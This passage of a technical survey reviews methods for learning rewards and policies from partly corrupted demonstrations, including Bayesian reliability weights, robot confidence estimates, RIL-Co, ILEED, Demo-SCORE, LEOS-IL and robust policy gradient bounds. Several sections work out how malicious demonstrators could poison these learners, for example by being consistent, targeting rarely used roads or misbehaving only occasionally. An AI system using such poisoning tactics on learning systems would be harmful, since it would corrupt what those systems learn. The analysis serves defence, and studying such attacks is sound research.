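Zheng and colleagues gave every action its own unknown α. They were interested in "sparse" noise, where most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong, so they needed a prior that favours values of α near 1 but allows some near 0. They found no standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with this property, so they wrote

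α = exp(−γ²), with p(γ) = (b/2)·exp(−b|γ|).

An action is fully reliable when γ = 0 and almost worthless when |γ| is large. The density p is a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The constant b, which Zheng and colleagues set to 1.5, controls how quickly the tails fall.

A Gaussian prior on γ has much shorter tails than the Laplace prior. In terms of α, the Laplace prior's density rises towards both ends of the range, α = 0 and α = 1. The density of a Gaussian prior with the same height at γ = 0 falls to zero as α approaches 0, so this prior practically rules out worthless actions. The table shows what the two priors imply for choices between a better ("good") action and a worse ("bad") one whose values differ by 4.

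| | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that α is below 0.1, before any data | 10% | 0.4% |
| Expected α after one good action | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Expected α after one bad action | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Expected α after ten bad actions sharing one α | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Expected α after nine good actions and one bad, sharing one α | 0.72 | 0.76 |

With the Gaussian prior, a single bad action keeps more than half its reliability and still distorts the reward. Even with the Laplace prior, one action is weak evidence, because a driver who chooses at random also makes the good choice half the time. Ten bad actions in a row are decisive evidence if they share a single α. But sharing α also keeps a bad action from being down-weighted when the driver behaves well at nine junctions and badly at the tenth.

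### Alternating between reliabilities and reward

The method is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables:

1. Start from an initial guess at the reward.
2. Keep the reward fixed and compute the expected reliability of each action.
3. Keep the reliabilities fixed and re-estimate the reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

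Step 2 has no exact solution. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the Laplace prior as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with different variances, giving each action its own variance to infer. An action that looks unreliable gets a wider Gaussian, which lets its γ grow further. The update divides a constant by the typical size of γ, the same form as Huber's weight c/|r| for distant points. They estimated this size by random sampling, using fewer than 80 samples on average, and the updates usually converged in under ten rounds.

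For step 3 they used PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm for exploring possible rewards. It makes small random changes to the reward, accepts or rejects each changed reward according to its probability given the data, and averages the rewards it visits. Planning takes the most computation, so PolicyWalk recomputes the best policy only when a change to the reward makes the old policy suboptimal.

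This is iterative reweighting with a different score. An action gets less weight when it is worse than the alternatives in the same state, so an unusual route isn't penalised if it is good under the reward. The expected reliability never reaches exactly zero. If both steps were exact, no round could reduce the likelihood of the data, but the sampling and a further approximation in step 3 remove that guarantee. As with Tukey's biweight, the loop can converge to more than one solution.

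### Results on grid worlds and Shenzhen taxis

The first experiments used grid worlds, which are simulated boards where each square has a penalty and the agent tries to reach an exit with the smallest total penalty. Zheng and colleagues generated trajectories from the softmax formula itself. For 90% of them, they drew α from a distribution with mean 0.9, and for the other 10% from one with mean 0.1. They inferred one α for each trajectory, although the model allows a different α for each action, to make the noisy trajectories easier to detect.

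They compared their method, which uses a Laplace prior, with a Gaussian-prior version and with ordinary Bayesian IRL. They measured the error in the reward, how well the inferred policy ranked the best action, the ratio of the reliabilities assigned to good and bad trajectories, and the accuracy of classifying trajectories as good or bad. The Laplace version did best on all four measures for the board sizes tested, and ordinary Bayesian IRL did poorly on all of them.

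These experiments favour the method because their noise has exactly the form the model assumes. The bad trajectories also weren't very bad. The costs had a standard deviation of 10, and a demonstrator with α = 0.1 still picks the better of two actions 73% of the time when their values differ by that much. None of the simulated demonstrators aimed for a wrong goal.

The second experiment used more than 3,000 real taxi trajectories from an area of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Most of the drivers were carrying passengers, but about 10% of the training trajectories came from vacant taxis or from drivers whom human labellers had marked as making obvious detours. Nobody knows the true cost of each road, so Zheng and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the routes of occupied taxis in held-out data. Under their method, the negative log-likelihoods of these trips clustered around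 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of 96% for each action the driver took. Both baselines did clearly worse. The method was also best at identifying vacant taxis in training sets from four days.

The taxi experiment measured prediction and detection but did not score a deployed policy against a true reward, so it is only indirect evidence that the inferred road costs were better.

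### Does the method handle only 10% random noise?

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) introduced a rival method for behaviour cloning in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*. They wrote that the 2014 method's prior is mostly task-dependent, that the method handles at most 10% random noise, and that it cannot handle structured adversarial behaviour, but they did not run it in their experiments.

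Zheng and colleagues tested only a 10% share, so their results don't show where the method fails, and it is a misreading to treat 10% as the limit. The claim about random noise doesn't fit the taxi data either, because a vacant taxi has a consistent goal, which is to find a passenger quickly, and some detours are deliberate fraud. But those drivers were trying to earn money, and nobody in the experiments designed trajectories to fool the method, so adversarial behaviour remains an untested risk.

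The objection to the prior is partly right. Zheng and colleagues carefully tuned b and the strength of the prior on the grid worlds, then used the same settings for the taxis. When they varied b from 0.5 to 4 on the taxi data, detection of vacant taxis changed little, though it got worse at the high end, where the prior tolerates fewer bad actions. This suggests that b does not need careful tuning when trajectories are long.

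The prior on α matters far more when trajectories are short. In the two-route example, each trip is a single choice, and 11.8% of trips are risky when δ = 10%. With b = 1.5, a separate α for each trip and no prior on the reward, the most likely penalty is 4.0, very close to the 3.89 that MaxEnt IRL infers from clean data. This match is a coincidence, because the prior implies about as many bad choices as this data contains. On clean data, where 2% of trips are risky, the same model infers a penalty of about 110. The prior implies more mistakes than the clean data contains, and only a very large gap in reward between the routes can explain why there are so few.

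### Consistent attackers and bad starting points

Suppose every trip passes ten junctions, honest drivers always take the better branch, and malicious drivers always take the worse one. If the current reward is right and the branches differ by 4 units, the table's fourth row applies to the malicious drivers. Their reliability falls to 0.02, and each of their actions has about 1% of its original influence on the reward. The lowest reliability in the model corresponds to random choice, so drivers who are consistently wrong appear even less reliable than drivers who toss a coin, and consistency alone doesn't help an attacker in this case.

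If the loop starts from a reward that favours the malicious branch, step 2 marks the honest drivers as unreliable and step 3 largely ignores them. Solving the ten-junction example for the points where the loop can settle gives a threshold of about 17% for the malicious share δ. Below this threshold, there are enough honest drivers to correct the reward from any starting point, even with very low weights. At δ = 20%, a loop that starts close to the attackers' reward stays there. A loop that starts from a neutral reward follows the majority, so it goes wrong only if more than half the drivers are malicious.

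An attacker who supplies a small share of all trajectories can still supply a large share of those on a particular road. If 3% of honest trips use a dangerous road, and an attacker who supplies 1% of all trajectories sends every one of them along it, about a quarter of the trips on that road are malicious. Zheng and colleagues' method gives each road segment its own cost, so data from the rest of the city do little to correct an error in that road's cost. On a road that no honest driver uses, the attacker's trips are the only direct evidence, and a reward that fits them makes them look reliable.

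An attacker can also drive well almost everywhere and misbehave in only a few places. With one α per trajectory, a driver who misbehaves at one junction in ten has a reliability of 0.72, and the bad action keeps about 70% of its influence. With a separate α for each action, the bad action keeps about 25%. Zheng and colleagues tested the version with one α per trajectory, which is therefore weaker against this kind of attack, although it is better at spotting drivers who misbehave throughout.

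No reweighting scheme of this kind can correct a fault that all the demonstrators share, because no demonstrator then differs from the rest. Perdikis (2023) tested unweighted MaxEnt IRL in a small grid-world study for a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards from Noisy Demonstrations*. Even without weighting, the method tolerated some random errors and some badly wrong trajectories, but it was more vulnerable when the same distortions affected every demonstration.

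### Robots that judge how well they can explain a person's input

Robotics researchers arrived at a similar method from a different problem. A person may guide a robot arm with a purpose that the robot has no feature for, such as keeping a cup away from someone's body. A standard IRL method will still interpret the movement as evidence about the features it has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, dealt with this by inferring the feature weights θ together with a confidence β, in the model

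P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β·θ·φ(τ)).

β has the same role as α above, though here it measures how well any available reward can explain the person. When β is close to zero, all trajectories are about equally probable under every θ, so the robot's beliefs about θ stay as they were. Because behaviour can't separate the scale of θ from the noise level, Bobu and colleagues fixed the length of θ at 1 to make values of β comparable.

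They asked 12 people to guide an arm carrying a cup. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The most probable β was about 100 for a single good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When a few demonstrations are poor, a shared β reduces confidence in all of them. Zheng and colleagues' separate reliabilities avoid this problem.

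When the participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot usually had low confidence in every explanation, as intended. But from another starting position, some of the movements that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that the laptop was what mattered. Malicious demonstrators could cause a similar problem, because high confidence means only that some available reward fits the behaviour. A malicious driver with a consistent goal that the features can express would get a high β if judged alone.

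Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it is moving. Their algorithm compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, or mostly in another direction, the model probably lacks what the person was trying to correct, and the robot changes its weights less. In a study with 12 new participants, this significantly reduced the robot's error when it lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, its error did not differ significantly from that of ordinary learning. Participants also reported that the robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it.

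### A separate reliability for each feature

The most recent work applies reliability to features instead of actions or people. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to the laptop. Down-weighting the whole demonstration would discard the good evidence about the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore gave each feature i its own value βᵢ:

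P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

The demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. If it is close to zero, either the person doesn't care about the feature or the person cares but didn't attend to it. To tell these cases apart, Merker and colleagues simulated how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they ignore it, and used a language model to remove features that don't matter for the task. If a remaining feature varied widely enough to suggest the demonstrator had ignored it, the robot named it and asked for new demonstrations. The reward fit then gave the original demonstrations a low β for that feature and the new ones a high β.

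In their study with 12 people and a real robot arm, a robot that named the neglected feature improved its reward score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without guidance, new demonstrations lowered the score by 0.018. The weighting seems to account for much of the gain, because fitting the same guided demonstrations without it lowered the score by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to every group, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. However, in the unguided groups, doing so required assuming that people had attended to a feature nobody had pointed out to them.

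Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and discards its beliefs about the neglected ones. Each question then asks the person to choose between two trajectories that differ in the neglected features. In simulations, the reward score after five questions was 13.0% higher on average than with standard preference learning, and 30.8% higher in the best case. The main weakness is that the robot can wrongly label a feature as neglected, in which case it discards good evidence and does worse until the person's answers replace it.

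The people in these robot studies were inattentive or misunderstood, and none were attackers. Malicious data could cause the same misdiagnosis. In the two-route example, a 10% malicious share raises the variance of the risk feature from 0.02 to 0.10, so a penalty that the honest drivers demonstrated clearly could look neglected. The robot would then discard the penalty and ask about it. If the person who answers is honest, this is safer than trusting the corrupted value.

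## Learning a weight for each trajectory or demonstrator, from 2019

Imitation learning covers every way of learning a task from demonstrations, including IRL and behaviour cloning. From 2019, several groups tried to learn how much each demonstration should count. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee et al., 2019) used confidence scores that describe how good a demonstration is, and needed them for only a small portion of the data. Someone still has to supply those scores, so later methods tried to do without them. Each relies instead on an assumption about how good data differ from bad, and that assumption determines which attackers it can detect. Almost all of them produce only a policy, so they are evidence about weighting but only indirect evidence about inferring rewards.

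### Keeping the demonstrations that agree with one another

The method closest to MaxEnt IRL is Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning, by Hussein and colleagues. It fits a policy of the form

π(a | s) ∝ exp(λ·f(s, a)),

where f(s, a) lists the features of taking action a in state s, and λ holds their weights. Without any weighting of demonstrations, the method would, like MaxEnt IRL, choose the most random (highest-entropy) policy that matches the average features of the data. Hussein and colleagues give each demonstration d a weight w_d between 0 and 1 and solve

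min over w, max over π, of Σ_d w_d Σ_s p(s | d)·H(π(· | s)), subject to Σ_d w_d = M.

H is the entropy of the policy's choice in a state, and p(s | d) is the share of its time that demonstration d spends in that state. The method chooses the policy to maximise the entropy and the weights to minimise it, and the policy must match the weighted feature averages. M, the minimum number of demonstrations that the user trusts, is an input to the method.

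The idea is that a bad demonstration contradicts the others, so a policy that also has to match it becomes more random. The algebra in their appendix leads to a more familiar description. The problem turns out to be the same as maximising

(1/M) Σ_d w_d·ℓ_d(λ)

over both λ and w, where ℓ_d is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the actions in demonstration d. For any fixed policy, the best weights are 1 for the M demonstrations with the highest ℓ_d and 0 for the rest. This is trimmed likelihood, with M as the number of demonstrations to keep. The problem is not convex, so the numerical solver can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

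Hussein and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one.

| Demonstrations | Weights | Accuracy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, by different routes | 0.5, 0.5 | 100% |
| Two correct, one adversarial | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 83% |
| Two correct, three random | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 92% |

The weights add up to one, so they are probably the w_d divided by M = 2. If so, the first row could not have come out differently. Accuracy is lower in the other rows probably because their two correct demonstrations followed the same route and so covered fewer squares. The bad demonstrations can't be the cause, since they had no weight.

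The next tests used two standard control problems: Mountain-Car, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upwards. Hussein and colleagues made adversarial demonstrations by replacing each of the expert's actions with the opposite one. With only correct demonstrations, their method did about as well as ordinary behaviour cloning. When they added an adversarial demonstration, their method gave it zero weight and performed as well as before, while ordinary cloning and two IRL methods got worse. Once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, every method learned a nearly random policy.

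The other methods described below were tested on bad data from unskilled, careless or partly trained demonstrators, or from random noise, not on deliberately wrong demonstrations.

*Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, a longer robotics paper by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, describes teaching a robot to make tea. An adversarial demonstration might leave out the water or the tea bag. They state that their method learns no reward. The weights λ score single actions, not their consequences. But they show that their cloning method is a special case of MaxEnt IRL in which the learner visits the same states as the expert, and they say that the weighting could be extended to MaxEnt IRL itself.

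In the two-route example, such an extension would recover the clean value of θ only if M were exactly right. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 10%, 882 trips take the safe route and 118 take the risky one. If M = 900, the best-fitting subset contains all 882 safe trips and any 18 of the risky ones, so the inferred θ is −3.89, the clean value. If M = 950, θ is −2.56. If M = 880, the method keeps only safe trips and the penalty becomes infinite.

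### Why a consistent attacker need not raise entropy

On the grid, the method detected random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones by three to two, because random actions raise the entropy regardless of their number. It may miss an attacker who always does the same wrong thing, since this may not raise the entropy.

Suppose 100 drivers pass the same ten junctions. Sixty are honest and take the wrong branch 10% of the time by mistake, and 40 are malicious and always take the wrong branch. A cautious user might trust only 40 of the demonstrations and set M = 40. The 40 malicious drivers agree perfectly, so a policy that copies them has zero entropy. No group of 40 honest drivers is likely to agree that well, because only about 21 of the 60 will have made no mistakes. The method therefore keeps the malicious minority and drops all the honest drivers. Setting M this low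 makes the failure possible.

A smaller group of attackers can succeed by going where no honest demonstrator goes. Suppose 90 drivers are honest, with the same 10% error rate, and ten are malicious. The malicious drivers leave by a third exit at the first junction and then pass nine junctions that no honest driver uses. They always turn the same way there, so the entropy at those junctions is zero. If the features allow the policy to treat each junction separately, then with M = 90 the method gets a lower average entropy by keeping all ten attackers and dropping the ten honest drivers who made the most mistakes. The average is then about 0.28 per junction, compared with 0.33 if it keeps exactly the honest drivers. Reversing the expert's actions, as in the Mountain-Car data, is much easier to detect because it contradicts the expert in states that the expert visits.

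### A classification loss in which bad data cancel out

Much of the other work builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier misclassifies as demonstrations. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between learner and classifier, not to malicious data. Training ideally ends when the classifier can no longer tell the two sets of pairs apart, so if 10% of the demonstrated pairs are bad, the learner reproduces those too.

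In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020), Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama proposed RIL-Co to prevent this. It uses a symmetric loss, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) has the same value for every classifier output z. If the same kind of data appears in equal amounts in both classes, its contributions to the loss add up to a constant and do not affect the classifier.

Let g be the expert share of the demonstrated pairs and κ the share of the learner's own behaviour that resembles the expert's. With a symmetric loss, the classifier's objective in a GAIL-style contest equals

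(g − κ) × (the objective of separating expert pairs from bad ones) + a constant.

While the learner is worse than the data, g − κ is positive and the classifier favours expert behaviour. But if g = 0.9 and the learner becomes more than 90% expert-like, g − κ turns negative and the classifier starts to favour the bad behaviour, which pulls the learner back towards the mixture.

RIL-Co replaces half of the learner's side of the comparison with bad demonstrations. This changes the factor to g − κ/2, which stays positive up to κ = 1 if g is above one half. The user only needs to know that most of the data come from the expert, not the exact value of g. Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that the expert's policy is then the solution, assuming that the learner's behaviour is always a mixture of the expert's and the bad demonstrators'.

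In practice nobody has labelled the bad examples, so the method has to find them. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a classifier on each. At each step, it uses each classifier to score 640 pairs from that classifier's own half, then gives the 128 that look least expert-like to the other classifier as bad examples. Exchanging examples makes it less likely that a classifier will reinforce its own mistakes. The learner uses one classifier's output as its reward during training, but the method discards the classifiers afterwards, so the result is only a policy.

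The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots. The bad data came from five less-trained versions of the expert policy and made up between 0% and 43% of the pairs. RIL-Co did best when the bad share was 20% or more. At about 9%, it was comparable to the best alternatives, including ordinary GAIL. On clean data, GAIL tended to do better. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect that automatically choosing the bad examples introduces some bias. These results give little reason to expect a benefit when the malicious share is small.

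Competent attackers may also be harder to detect than partly trained policies. Early in training, the learner is clumsy and the classifiers have only its behaviour to compare with the demonstrations, so they probably flag clumsy demonstrations first. At that stage, they might miss an attacker who drives skilfully to the wrong place.

### Weights calculated from GAIL's own classifier

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, kept GAIL's classifier but multiplied each demonstrated state-action pair's contribution by a weight w(s, a). They show that the ideal weight is exp(A(s, a)/β). The advantage A is how much better the action is than the demonstrators' average in that state, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. Learning from data weighted this way amounts to imitating a better policy than the one that produced the data.

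Without the true reward, nobody can calculate A. Wang and colleagues estimate it from quantities that GAIL already has:

w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1)·π(a | s)]^(1/(β + 1)),

where D is the classifier's probability that the pair came from the learner and π is the learner's current policy. A pair gets a high weight if it looks like a demonstration and the learner is also likely to choose it. Training starts with all weights equal to 1, then alternates between recalculating the weights and improving the policy. The formula needs a nearly perfect classifier, which is more realistic early in training, so the method stops updating the weights after a while.

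The derivation also treats A as the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrators choose the action, which amounts to assuming that common actions are good. The weighting raises each action's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1, an action that makes up 10% of the data in some state falls to 1.2%. But if 60% of the data in that state come from an attacker who always takes the same action, the attacker's share rises to 69%.

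In the two-route example, sharpening with β = 1 doubles θ. At δ = 10%, the inferred penalty goes from 2.01 to 4.02, which happens to be close to the clean value of 3.89. But on clean data, it goes from 3.89 to 7.78. The weighting exaggerates whatever preference the data already show, whether or not anybody has tampered with them.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that have to travel as far as possible. In one set of tests, half of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and half from an early stage of its training. The four-legged Ant robot travelled 182 units with the weighted version and 114 with ordinary GAIL, compared with 178 for the expert. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, travelled 190 units with the weighted version and 85 with ordinary GAIL, compared with 196 for the expert. When the demonstrations came from three stages of training, their average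 weights on the Ant task were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587, from least to most skilled.

They also varied the share of optimal demonstrations on the Ant task. Both the weighted and the unweighted method failed when 12.5% or less were optimal. Weighting helped when between 25% and 75% were optimal, and made little difference when all of them were. A related paper, *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021), keeps or drops each demonstration instead of giving it a continuous weight.

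GAIL's classifier gives the learner a reward during training, but that reward changes as the learner does. Wang and colleagues note that recovering a reward function from GAIL is hard. Their method therefore also produces only a policy.

A recent retest was less favourable. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, adapted the weights to demonstrations that record states but not actions. Their bad data were motions that the robot could not physically perform. In a simple task where half of the demonstrations were too fast, the weighted method succeeded 20% of the time and the unweighted one 15%. When three of the five demonstrated paths were infeasible, the weighted method still succeeded 20% of the time, but the unweighted one succeeded 50% of the time.

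In the task with five paths, the method identified the infeasible demonstrations, which ended with an average weight of 0.001, compared with 0.298 for feasible ones. It still failed more often than the method that ignored the difference, so the weights were not the obvious cause. Takebayashi and colleagues succeeded in every trial of that task by comparing demonstrations with movements the robot had already made, and increasing the weight of more demonstrations as the robot gained experience.

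### Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

A single trajectory is often too short to judge. If the dataset records who provided each one, a method can combine the evidence from everything a person did. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method of this kind, called ILEED. It estimates a good policy π and, for each demonstrator i, a level of expertise eᵢ(s) that can differ from state to state. It explains poor actions as random choices. For a finite set of actions this amounts to

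Pᵢ(a | s) = eᵢ(s)·π(a | s) + (1 − eᵢ(s))/(number of actions).

ILEED fits the policy and the expertise levels together by maximum likelihood. It follows from the formula that each action affects the estimate of π in proportion to the probability that it came from the first term rather than the second. Suppose a driver chooses between two branches, and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 98%. If the driver's expertise is 0.9, taking that branch has a weight of 0.95 and taking the other has a weight of 0.26. If the driver's expertise is 0.1, the weights are 0.18 and 0.004.

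This resembles the per-action reliabilities of 2014, but ILEED learns only a policy, not a reward. It judges an action by its probability under that policy rather than by how good its consequences are. As with the 2014 method, a driver who always takes the wrong branch has almost no influence if the policy starts out roughly right. If most drivers at a junction are malicious, ILEED can instead give them the most weight and discount the others. An attacker who uses many accounts could also prevent ILEED from combining the evidence from those accounts.

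Beliaev and colleagues report that estimating expertise greatly improved performance when demonstrators differed in skill. They acknowledge that a single number per state is a simple model of bad behaviour, and they had not yet analysed how closely the estimated levels match true expertise when it varies between states.

### Correcting actions instead of discarding them

All the methods so far either imitate an action or partly ignore it. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, argue that a person who misses the puck in air hockey was still trying to hit it. Their method, Counter-BC, allows the learner to move each demonstrated action by up to a distance Δ. For a pair (s, a), let C be the set of actions within Δ of a. The loss is

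−Σ π̂(a′ | s)·log π(a′ | s), summed over the actions a′ in C,

where π̂ is the policy's own probability, rescaled to add up to one within C. The loss is small when the policy confidently chooses any action inside C, and large when it confidently chooses one outside. The learner can therefore pick whichever nearby actions make its behaviour most consistent across similar states. At Δ = 0, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. If Δ is too large, the policy becomes too simple and may do worse than cloning.

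Sagheb and Losey collected demonstrations from 20 people in three simulated tasks and created artificial ones with several kinds of random noise. Over 50 runs, Counter-BC earned significantly higher average rewards than ordinary cloning and three other variants, including a simplified ILEED that did not use information about who had provided which data. The advantage grew as the noise increased, although in a car-racing task every method was close to chance at the highest noise level. The same people then taught a real robot arm to play air hockey, and Counter-BC again outperformed the alternatives.

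Counter-BC assumes that all the teachers are trying to show the same task, which excludes malicious ones. A robust loss such as Huber's limits the influence of distant points. Counter-BC does almost the opposite, because it barely penalizes small deviations and lets actions far outside the circle have as much influence as before. It never drops a demonstration, and an attacker whose actions differ from the expert's by much more than Δ would keep most of their influence. Like other forms of cloning, it produces a policy but no reward.

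### Judging demonstrations by what happens when the robot copies them

The methods above look for bad data in the demonstrations themselves. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, used the robot's own successes and failures. Every demonstration in their datasets completed the task, but some used techniques that the robot could not reproduce reliably, such as picking up a spoon by its edge. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

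1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task at several stages of that training, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. Train small classifiers to predict success from the robot's state, and choose the one that works best on attempts from a later stage.
4. Score each demonstration by its average predicted chance of success, discard those below a threshold, and retrain the policy on the rest.

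The threshold is the average prediction over the attempts used to train the chosen classifier, so the user does not have to specify how much of the data is bad. In a simulated task where a robot places a square nut on a peg, Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. The average success rate rose from 79.9% with all the data to 94.4%. Adding the robot's successful attempts to the data without removing anything gave 88.2%. Without the check against a later stage of training, the success rate was 88.5%. With 10 attempts at each training stage instead of 100, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%.

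On four tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, the rate rose from 0% to 20%.

Demo-SCORE doesn't need most demonstrations to be good, but it does need a first policy that succeeds at least occasionally and a reliable way to recognise success. The success label acts as a crude reward supplied from outside. Because it measures only whether the task was completed, a malicious demonstration that completes the task by a dangerous route would count as a success, and Demo-SCORE would tend to keep it if the robot could copy it reliably. Chen and colleagues did not test such data, and their method also outputs only a policy.

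### A retest with six unequal demonstrators

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, compared several of these methods and proposed a new one, LEOS-IL. Like ILEED, it estimates each demonstrator's expertise, but it allows bad behaviour to be consistent. It assumes that every demonstrator provides a mixture of pairs from the same good policy and the same bad policy, in different proportions. Let eᵢ be the good share of demonstrator i's pairs, μᵢ the demonstrator's share of the dataset, and f(s, a) a score for the probability that a pair is good. With the setting used in the paper, the probability that a pair came from demonstrator i is proportional to

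μᵢ·[eᵢ·f + (1 − eᵢ)(1 − f)].

The dataset records who provided each pair, so a classifier can learn to predict the demonstrator from the pair. Suppose two demonstrators provide equally many pairs, and 90% of the first's pairs are good but only 10% of the second's. A pair that is certainly good then has a 90% chance of coming from the first. The method uses this relationship to infer each pair's score from the predicted probabilities of who provided it. It starts with random values of eᵢ, fits f, resets each eᵢ to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with a score above 0.5, and repeats. If the estimated values of eᵢ are almost equal, it starts again.

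A learner then uses −log(1 − f) as its reward. LEOS-IL is therefore the only method here that uses an explicit score as a reward in the final training. But f measures how likely a pair is to come from the good policy, not the goal of that policy, and the method keeps adjusting f as the learner changes. Pan and colleagues prove that maximising this reward recovers the good policy only under a restrictive condition. Without it, the learner may repeat a few high-scoring actions.

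In the main test, six demonstrators each provided 5,000 pairs, and the share of good pairs ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators. The bad pairs came from an early stage of the expert's training. The table gives the average true reward of the resulting policies.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,342 | 2,318 | 21 | 308 |
| GAIL | 1,387 | 3,036 | 77 | 949 |
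| RIL-Co | 102 | 1,632 | 29 | 1,187 |
| Wang and colleagues' weights | 1,744 | 4,336 | 116 | 665 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,526 | 17 | 440 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 8,751 | 305 | 3,959 |
| GAIL on the good pairs only | 5,660 | 9,278 | 294 | 3,703 |
| The bad policy itself | 1,266 | 4,030 | 42 | 554 |

The earlier methods often did little better than the policy behind the bad data, and sometimes worse. The test was unfair to RIL-Co, because half of the pairs were bad and its theory requires an expert majority. ILEED models poor demonstrations as random choices, but the bad policy here was consistent. The poor results are harder to excuse for Wang and colleagues' weights, since their own experiments included datasets that were half bad. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to the assumption that GAIL's classifier is nearly perfect early in training.

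With 90% of the pairs bad, LEOS-IL still scored 5,932 on the Ant task, close to its result with half the data bad. At first, only about 52% of the pairs it labelled as good were actually good, but further training alongside the learner raised this to 98%.

These results depend on a setting chosen with knowledge of the bad share. While training the learner, LEOS-IL treats a fixed fraction of the pairs, those with the highest scores, as good. Pan and colleagues set that fraction to the true good share, which was 10% in the harder test. When they set it to 15%, the Ant score fell to 3,663, and at 20% it fell to 1,757. Setting it too low did much less harm, with a score of 5,888 at 5%.

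LEOS-IL also needs a person to identify which of the two policies is the good one. More data of the same kind cannot do this, because the formula above gives the same probabilities if f and every eᵢ are replaced by 1 − f and 1 − eᵢ. Pan and colleagues asked an expert to check the labels of five pairs, and found that one pair was enough. With malicious demonstrators, the person who checks the labels would have to be honest, because the outcome would depend on their answer.

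## What has been proved about learning from partly corrupted data, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, researchers have proved worst-case theorems for three close relatives of IRL: reinforcement learning, behaviour cloning, and learning a reward from comparisons between trajectories. These theorems cover every attack within stated limits, including attacks by someone who knows exactly how the method works, whereas experiments like the retest of LEOS-IL cover only the kinds of bad data their designers tried.

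### An attacker who controls a share of the episodes

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied ordinary reinforcement learning, where the machine observes rewards directly. The attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, watches every step, and can replace any reward or next state with any other. The only restriction is that the attacker can interfere in at most a share δ of the episodes. An episode is one run of the task, so δ corresponds to the share of trajectories that are malicious.

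They proved that some loss is unavoidable. For every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy whose expected total reward is within

δ / (2(1 − γ))

of the best possible. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the unavoidable loss is δ/2 of the maximum, or 5% of it at δ = 10%. The proof resembles the earlier argument about two normal distributions. It uses two environments that have no good policy in common, and the attacker can make one look like the other by tampering with a share δ of the episodes.

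The best algorithm Zhang and colleagues found has a much weaker guarantee. They started from natural policy gradient, a standard method that repeatedly fits a linear model of the total reward each action leads to, then makes the better actions more likely. If the fake rewards must stay between 0 and 1, this method keeps its loss to order √δ without any protection. If the fake rewards can be of any size, Zhang and colleagues replace the least-squares fit with a robust one called SEVER, which applies the filter for excess variance to each data point's gradient (its pull on the fit) instead of to the raw data. The resulting method, filtered policy gradient, has a loss of order δ^(1/4), and the user does not have to know δ.

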